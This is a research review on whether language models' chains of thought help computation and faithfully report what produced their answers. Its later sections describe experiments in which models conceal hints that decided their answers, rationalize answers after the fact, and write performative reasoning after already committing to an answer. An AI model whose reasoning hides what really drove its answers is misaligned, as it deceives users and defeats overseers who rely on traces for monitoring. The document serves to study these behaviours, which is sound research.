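Filler tokens, such as dots between the question and the answer, give the network extra positions to compute at in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. The dots are the same whatever the problem, so they can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. A 96-layer model with 200 dots still has only 96 layers in sequence. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that even a very large number of dots would not let a transformer compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations, again assuming the standard conjecture.

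Some problems can be solved in parallel. Pfau and colleagues used one called 3SUM, in which the task is to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three items qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. Twelve items form 220 triples but only 66 pairs. The model can use each dot to add up one pair and look for a third item that completes it. It can process the pairs in parallel because none depends on the result of another.

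A small transformer with 4 layers and 34 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 100% accuracy on lists of 12 three-digit items when it had dots as extra tokens. Without dots it reached only 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. It learned the task either way on lists of 6 items, so the dots helped only when the problem was too big for the network to solve at once.

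Models learned this solution only under special conditions. The successful model was trained on a mixture of dots and examples with the sums of the pairs written out. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 items in all three runs. Pfau and colleagues also tried written examples in which each step depended on the one before, as is usual in human reasoning. The models learned to solve problems by writing out such steps, but in eight of nine runs they did not learn to solve them using dots.

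Most of what people write about solving problems is serial in this way, so we would not expect ordinary pretraining to teach a model to use dots. Early tests fit that expectation. Pfau and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly.

### Large models that benefit from filler

Newer models benefit from filler tokens without being trained to use them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported this in December 2025 for math problems answered without a chain of thought. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda then tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Each prompt contained ten solved examples that gave the answer without any reasoning steps. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came before every answer, including the model's own. The arithmetic problems had five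 to seven nested operations, and the multiplication problems had four-digit factors. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
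| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

These gains are real but much smaller than those from written steps on the same problems, and they vary a lot between models and tasks. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting but did gain from other kinds of filler, and the best kind depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained.

Filler can also change accuracy without helping the model compute the answer. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Baherwani and colleagues also blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, and Qwen3-235B still did better with filler than without on multiplication without solved examples. The filler tokens couldn't help work on a question they had no access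 to, so they must have changed something else, such as how the model distributes its attention.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides better evidence that models can use filler to compute. One of its tasks is to solve a chain of equations with made-up variable names, such as finding 3*da* − 79 when *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21. The intermediate values are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. With filler, accuracy on this task rose from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2, another open-weight model. Filler placed before the question did not help on any of the paper's tasks. This is expected if the models use filler to work on the question, because tokens can attend only to earlier text.

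They then tested whether the answer depends on what the network computes at the dots. They paired 409 problems that had the same arithmetic but a different middle value (the 81 in the example). While the model worked on one problem, they replaced the numbers stored at the dots with those from the partner problem. The partner's answer rose from 236th to 15th among the model's candidates for the next token. The model's answer changed in about 35% of cases, but became the partner's answer in only 6%. The dots were identical in both problems, so the network must have stored information about the particular problem at those positions.

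Brauer and colleagues also looked for the intermediate values inside DeepSeek V3. When the model answered immediately, the values appeared in successive layers at the answer's position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread out over the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down. We would expect this pattern if dots add parallel computation to a single pass and written steps start new passes. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, so it doesn't prove that the model used different algorithms.

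### Demonstrations with invalid logic

Dots have no content. Other research uses incorrect reasoning steps to test whether the model needs correct steps or only text that looks like steps.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports that demonstrations with invalid reasoning still gave high accuracy on tasks such as GSM8K. Critics replied that such findings came from too few tasks, and easy ones. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues therefore repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest tasks from a large benchmark, in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). They found that demonstrations with invalid logic improved performance about as much as valid ones. They also found that some prompts in earlier work contained unintended logical errors.

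The experiments put incorrect steps in the prompt, not in the model's own output, so they don't show that models can reach correct answers without correct reasoning. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* reports that the model's own steps looked much the same after invalid demonstrations as after valid ones. The model evidently learned from the demonstrations to work through the problem in stages, then used arithmetic it already knew. Stechly and colleagues tried incorrect demonstrations of joining the last letters of words, and their results fit the same explanation. These results are further evidence that demonstrations bring out existing procedures, but they leave open what happens when the model itself writes nonsense.

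### Mazes and the wrong search

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to write nonsense. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, where a program can check every step. The traces came from A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths. For each cell it reaches, A\* adds the number of moves so far to an estimate of the moves remaining, here the distance to the goal ignoring walls. It always explores the cell with the lowest total next.

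The trace is a log of this search. A "create" line adds a cell to the list of cells to explore, and a "close" line marks a cell as explored. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the line that closes the start is "close 1 3 c0 c3", where c0 means the path so far has no moves and c3 means at least three remain.

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that checks a trace by replaying it line by line. The trace is invalid if it enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just explored, or closes a cell that isn't on the list. It is also invalid if it never reaches the goal or leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer. The path itself counts as correct if every move is legal and it ends at the goal, even if it isn't the shortest.

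The models had about 380 million weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they trained on 500,000 mazes. One group trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. The other trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, following the earlier Searchformer project. Within each group, some models learned from correct traces. Others learned from "swapped" traces, which paired each maze with the search log from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. Another model trained on Wilson mazes and their solutions without traces.

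The table shows the share of correct paths on 1,000 new mazes of each kind. Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, like the Wilson mazes, while Drunkard's Walk mazes look like caves.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
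| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they matched or beat the models trained on correct traces in nearly every column. The largest differences, in the last row, remained when the researchers repeated the Searchformer training from a different random starting point and when they swapped the traces in a different way.

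A search through another maze contains no information about the maze the model has to solve, so something else must explain why training on such traces works better than training on solutions alone. The trace may work like filler, giving the network thousands of extra positions at which to process the maze. Or learning to predict search logs may teach the network how cells connect, which also helps it write paths. Training a model with dots in place of the traces would help separate these explanations.

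Consistency seems to matter too. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped, but recovered when all of them were. A model trained on a mixture has no way to predict whether the trace it is writing will help with the answer.

It is harder to explain why swapped traces should be better than correct ones. Among the models trained on Searchformer mazes, 31% of traces from the correct-trace model contained malformed lines, against 4% from the swapped-trace model. The correct-trace models also often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit. The reason may be that a failed search leads to a wrong answer only if the model relies on it, and otherwise just wastes time. If so, the correct-trace models were using the content of their traces, which lowered their accuracy on mazes where they could not search reliably.

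### Valid traces and correct answers

Valmeekam and colleagues also measured what share of valid traces were followed by a correct path in the models trained on correct traces. The share was 97.7% on Wilson mazes and 92.0% on depth-first mazes for the Wilson model, and ranged from 81.1% to 93.0% for the Searchformer model. They argue that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct path, since otherwise all these figures would be 100%.

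That standard is demanding because a single bad line makes a whole trace invalid, and these traces are long. At five tokens per line, a trace of 4,250 tokens has 850 lines, and a model that gets 99.9% of lines right would complete it without an error only 43% of the time. A figure of 97.7% for such traces suggests the model had learned to imitate the search very well on familiar mazes.

The link weakened on harder problems. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on Wilson mazes whose correct traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens:

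| Length of the correct trace | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Longer traces have more places for errors, which could explain much of the decline in the last column. But almost half of the correct solutions to the hardest mazes had at least one invalid line in their traces. Some lines therefore do not affect the answer, or the model can recover from mistakes in them. The fall in correct paths is another failure of length generalization, since an algorithm that solves mazes with traces of 3,500 tokens would also solve mazes with traces of 4,000.

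Reinforcement learning made the models better at mazes but not consistently better at writing valid traces. Each model trained on a further 10,000 problems, using the same kind of training as DeepSeek. The Searchformer model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, while the share of valid traces among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The Wilson model's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its validity stayed at about 98%. The Wilson model with swapped traces rose from 83.3% to 99.5% and still produced no valid traces. This is as one would expect, because rewarding correct answers doesn't favor preserving the meaning of a trace unless the answer depends on it.

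The length of a trace is also a poor guide to difficulty outside the training data. The researchers measured difficulty by the length of the log that A\* produces. For the Wilson model on Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the two lengths was 0.98, so the model almost always wrote longer traces for harder mazes. On Searchformer mazes, the correlation was 0.02. They also gave the model 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in open space, where finding a path is trivial. It solved only 5 of them and often wrote until it reached the length limit. A long trace can therefore mean that a problem is unfamiliar rather than hard. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that length is "largely agnostic" to difficulty, which fits the unfamiliar mazes but not the familiar ones.

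### The case against calling traces "thinking"

Kambhampati and colleagues, several of whom worked on the maze study, conclude from it that researchers should stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking, because the words encourage people to trust an answer based on text that may have little to do with it. In a study of their own, people who saw a model's trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They advise verifying the answer itself.

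They deny only that a user can rely on the trace to mean what it appears to mean, or to lead logically to the answer. They leave open that some traces may be interpretable. If a trace does make sense to a reader, they suggest, this may be because the training data contained similar explanations, not because the network computed what the sentences describe. They explicitly exempt research into how the tokens help the model itself, as well as instructions that a model sends to other software, which have to mean something outside the model.

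One explanation, which its proponents call speculative, is that a trace may be a learned addition to the prompt rather than thinking. For a given question, some extra text makes a correct answer more likely, and training teaches the model to produce such text, whether or not it means anything to people. Because this explanation covers both dots and worked solutions, it doesn't predict when the content will matter.

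One of their arguments is that no theory connects the meaning of intermediate tokens with the solution. The theorems on serial computation provide part of such a connection. If a transformer solves the shell game at every length by writing steps, those steps must carry information about the order of the cups. Steps that were the same for every list of instructions, or that came from a different list, would only be filler, and filler isn't enough. But the theorems don't require the information to be legible. A model could write "aha" for one order and "wait" for another. The theorems therefore support the view that content matters on long serial problems, but they don't refute the warning to human readers.

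### Do the words matter in large models?

Experiments on reasoning models suggest that the content of particular sentences does matter. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used three methods to measure how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects what follows:

- They had the model continue 100 times from a given sentence and compared the final answers with those it reached when a sentence with a different meaning took its place.
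- They looked for sentences that receive an unusual amount of attention from all later ones.
- They blocked attention to one sentence and measured how this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence.

All three methods identified a few sentences with far more influence than the rest, typically ones where the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step. If the trace were only filler, replacing a sentence with one that means something different should have little effect on the answer.

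This is good evidence against the idea that traces in large models are interchangeable padding, but it doesn't refute Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the study as an example of the research they exempt. A sentence such as "let me check that again" can change everything that follows without accurately describing what happened in the network. A few sentences can also matter a great deal while long stretches between them contribute little.

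The maze results may not carry over to large models. A network that starts from random weights learns what "create" and "close" mean only from its training examples, so if those examples pair every maze with the wrong search, it learns that the search is irrelevant. Large models, by contrast, are pretrained on an enormous amount of text in which conclusions follow from the steps before them.

The evidence from pretrained models is mixed. Kambhampati and colleagues report that models from the Llama and Qwen families, fine-tuned to answer questions, did better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. They also cite work by others in which a model improved considerably over its starting point after training on traces full of wrong calculations. But Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their own maze experiment with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, and the results were different. They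 fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces in plain English:

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Swapped traces did worse than solutions alone on four of the five kinds of maze, so their improvement over no fine-tuning most likely came from the solutions that accompanied them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have practised on mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format. They still see these figures as support for their earlier findings, because swapped traces led to far better results than no fine-tuning, which left the model at 1.3% on Wilson mazes. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five kinds.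 On depth-first mazes, which the model had not trained on, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 percentage points over solutions alone, and every correct path followed a fully valid trace.

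## Whether the written steps report what produced the answer

A trace can be useful without being faithful, yet many people use traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Some add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Others cut or damage the trace and check whether the answer changes. Still others compare answers to paired questions, or predict the answer from the model's internal activations before the trace ends. A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another.

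### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts. In some prompts, the correct options in the demonstrations followed a positional pattern, and other prompts attributed one option to an authority. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but that the chains of thought never mentioned the cues.

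The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic of the test. If the trace alone determined the answer, similar traces should lead to the same answer. The traces were similar in that none of them mentioned the cue, yet the answers depended on it. The argument is only approximate, because a cue can bias the steps towards one option without being mentioned in them.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A test of this kind has four steps:

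1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. The hint may be a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A), made-up metadata that lists (A) as the answer, or grading code that accepts only (A).
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

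The third step is a weak point because a model can change its answer by chance. With only four options, it will sometimes switch to the hinted one without using the hint, and the test then wrongly counts its trace as unfaithful.

### Hints in open-weight reasoning models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to wrong answers, for a total of 41,832 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the traces acknowledged the hints. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

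How often the models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint, so a rate measured with one kind is a poor guide to the rate for others. The models acknowledged hints that offered unauthorized access to the answer in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and an answer they had supposedly given earlier in 35.5%. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

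Reasoning models usually write a trace and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted option:

| Where the hint words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answer would therefore miss most of the acknowledgments, though the share missed varied greatly by model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, used hint words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, hint words appeared in the trace but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

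In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets a similar gap as a sign that models recognize the influence of hints but suppress it in their answers, but counting words can't establish this. An answer leaves out most of what is in the trace, whatever the topic, and an answer that is little more than a letter has no room to mention a hint. The search words also include "consistent", "source" and "pattern", which occur in ordinary reasoning, and a trace of several thousand tokens has many more chances to contain one than the answer does. On the other hand, the search misses acknowledgments that use different words.

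### How much the classifier matters

A person or program has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applies three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first looks for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second adds a panel of three language models, which vote on the cases the patterns miss. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which assesses whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The table shows the share of traces each classifier counted as faithful.

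| Model | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models according to the panel method but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth and third, respectively. All three figures for DeepSeek-R1 are far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, but Chen and colleagues used different prompts and a different version of the model.

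The classifiers disagreed most about the professor's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of these traces as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted only 53.9%. They gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases, but classifiers with these rates would agree in 53.7% by chance. The panel method alone called the trace faithful in 883 of the 2,034 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone did so in 2.

The traces nearly always mention the professor, so the disagreement is about whether they present the professor's opinion as a reason. A model might write that a professor favours (A), go through the options and then give other reasons for choosing (A). That trace mentions the hint but doesn't acknowledge that it decided the answer. Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is correct, and recommends reporting a range.

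Some of the figures are less certain than they look. The panel received only 4,000 characters of each trace, so it could miss later acknowledgments. The text-pattern rates for the separate kinds of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, not the reported 74.4%. The figures comparing the panel method with Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with each other.

### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a network with billions of weights.

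The hint test classified at least 80% of the traces from three models with 3 to 8 billion weights as unfaithful. Those traces then went through two other tests. The first replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which it did for more than 20% of the traces in many settings and for 60% in one. The second trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether its direct answer changed. For the smallest model, it changed for at least half of the testable traces.

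These results show that the content of many traces was connected with the answer, but not that the traces reported the hint. A further experiment found that hints affected the answer partly by influencing the steps, even in traces that never mentioned the hint. A reader of such a trace would see some of the reasoning that led to the answer but wouldn't know that a hint had influenced it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. If *c* of *n* sampled traces mention it, this is

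1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the figure for Google's Gemma-3-4B was close to 0.9 for 16 traces. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and for two less conspicuous hints, more samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava see the increase as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. The result shows that a model can mention the hint, while users normally read only one trace.

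The distinction between an unfaithful trace and an incomplete one is most convincing when the trace omits only minor influences. In these tests, the hint changed the answer, so a trace that doesn't mention it omits a decisive factor.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

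One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The model was evidently using the text in the trace.

They summarized each test with a number that is 0 if cutting or corrupting the trace never changes the answer, and higher the more often and the later in the trace it does:

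| Questions | Cutting | Mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The written reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. Text that a model writes after its answer is settled is called post-hoc reasoning.

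If removing the written steps doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need them, but they may still be accurate. A model that has memorized that 12 × 12 is 144 might write that 120 + 24 = 144. It would give the same answer without this step, and whether the step is faithful depends on what the network did internally. Lanham and colleagues make the same point: post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. If the answer does change, the model used the text, but the text may still omit other influences, such as a hint.

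Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models depended less on their traces on most tasks, which they describe as less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a replication with other models, questions whether the measure captures faithfulness. As the table shows, a model that gets 96% of questions right without a trace has few answers left for the trace to change, so the measure partly reflects how well the model can answer directly.

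### Contradictory answers to paired questions

Planted hints and damaged traces are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and removed pairs where the same answer could be right for both questions. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, using a chain of thought.

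In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that the comparison isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

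Random mistakes could produce some contradictions, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On all questions about the same property and comparison, such as which of two films came out later, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against this leaning.

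GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, or about 18 pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had a rate of 0.04%, or 2 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a much larger budget. It wrote longer traces and made up reasons for answers to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, because the model seems to lean towards yes or no first and then find an argument for it. They acknowledge that reversing a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and therefore its answer. In that case each trace could be faithful, even though the two contradict each other. Two findings favour rationalization, though the researchers describe this evidence as preliminary. Models sometimes kept the facts the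 same for one version of a question and altered them for the other, and the researchers could partly predict which way a model would lean from its internal state before the reasoning began.

These rates are not comparable with those from the hint tests, because they are shares of all pairs under strict conditions, while the hint tests include only cases in which the model followed the hint. A model can be consistent and still omit something, so the 0.04% rate doesn't mean that nearly all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces are faithful.

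### Reading the answer before the trace ends

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what a model writes with what its internal state indicates about the answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and predicted each final answer from partial traces in three ways:

- A probe, a small program trained for this purpose, read the numbers inside the network.
- The model itself had to answer immediately.
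- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported whether it indicated a final answer.

They call a trace performative if the first two methods can predict the answer well before a reader can. This happened often on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start.

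As the trace went on, the accuracy of the probe and the reader rose more similarly on GPQA-Diamond's harder, graduate-level science questions than on MMLU. The researchers measured how differently the two rose, with 0 meaning that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

A probe finds information that predicts the answer, but the model may not have decided yet. An early leaning might predict the final answer even if the model would have switched answers after finding a counterargument. Forcing an answer gives similar results, which makes this less of a concern, but a model that is 90% confident can still have reason to check. For example, on a question about Python, the probe became 90% confident of the answer for an older version. The model then wrote that the question was about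 Python 3, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

Boppana and colleagues also examined steps where a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization. There were 20 such steps per thousand in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 45 per thousand in the others. That difference is less clear-cut than they suggest when they write that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. The steps also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction, so they are a sign of real uncertainty, but not a dependable one.

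### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which an answer becomes settled. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence in that answer, *pᵢ*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, *pᵢ* − *pᵢ*₋₁.

Every trace has a largest increase, so the definition doesn't guarantee a sudden decision. But for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In many traces, the model made confident wrong guesses before the boundary and later revised them. The boundary usually came well before the end. Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13 to 23% of the tokens on average, depending on the questions, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

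To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they left that part intact and changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, these rates fell to 27% and 72%, respectively. They conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer. The 20% test supports this better than the 50% test, in which changing the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases.

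The study included a trace only if the model was wrong without one and the full trace raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. So even when a model needed its trace, much of the text came after the answer had settled. One trace can contain both steps that produce the answer and steps that only follow it.

Boppana and colleagues found that early commitment depends on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family matters more. The choice of traces probably explains part of this disagreement. Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text on easy questions that a model can answer without a trace, and Scalena and colleagues left those questions out. They also warn that the later steps may have uses their test can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions.

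### Tasks that require written steps

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied to the hint studies with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which argues that a trace is better understood as a scratchpad than as a report. A model that can use a hint such as "the answer is (A)" in a single forward pass doesn't need to write about it, but if the model has to work the hint out, the steps should appear in the trace.

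To keep models from guessing the answers, METR replaced multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the answer is the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR asked each model to solve the clues without writing any steps, and classified a clue as requiring written steps if the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less. The three clues that METR had taken from earlier tests were all trivial by this measure, with probabilities of at least 99%.

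METR examined 21,272 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with clues that required written steps. It found only three that were plausibly unfaithful, and even those might have been labelling errors. METR used a relaxed definition, under which a trace is faithful if it either mentions the clue or contains every major step needed to work it out. For example, if the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then add 7. That trace counts as faithful because it contains the calculation, even though it misrepresents where the calculation came from. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

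METR also gave the traces to another model, OpenAI's o3, without the clues. It correctly identified 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't, so the traces were informative even when they didn't acknowledge the clue. But if only one trace in a hundred used a clue, about four-fifths of the traces o3 flagged would be false alarms.

METR wrote a special prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. This prompt may also have made the models more open about using the clues. A later model may be able to use a clue without the written steps that models needed in early 2025, and the argument would not apply to that model.

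### Faithfulness and ability

The early-commitment results on MMLU show that models often write steps for questions they can already answer, but not that chains of thought are useless. Every trace in the study by Scalena and colleagues helped the model with a problem it had got wrong without one, and on AQuA, the trace raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. Someone who tested only easy questions would find mostly unnecessary steps and could wrongly conclude that the model never needs them.

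A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the text is a true account, as the models trained on swapped maze traces illustrate. A model can also depend on its trace without becoming much more accurate. On LogiQA, cutting the trace changed many answers, yet the trace raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it made right.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, directly measured the relation between faithfulness and correctness. For each step in a trace, they identified the earlier steps that logically support it. They then compared how much the model's prediction of the step depended on those supporting steps with how much it depended on the rest of the preceding text. Suppose a step has a probability of 0.1 given only the question, 0.4 given the supporting steps as well, and 0.8 given everything before it. The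 supporting steps multiply the probability by 4, and the rest of the text doubles it. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the supporting steps account for two units of dependence and the rest of the text for one, so the step is one-third unfaithful.

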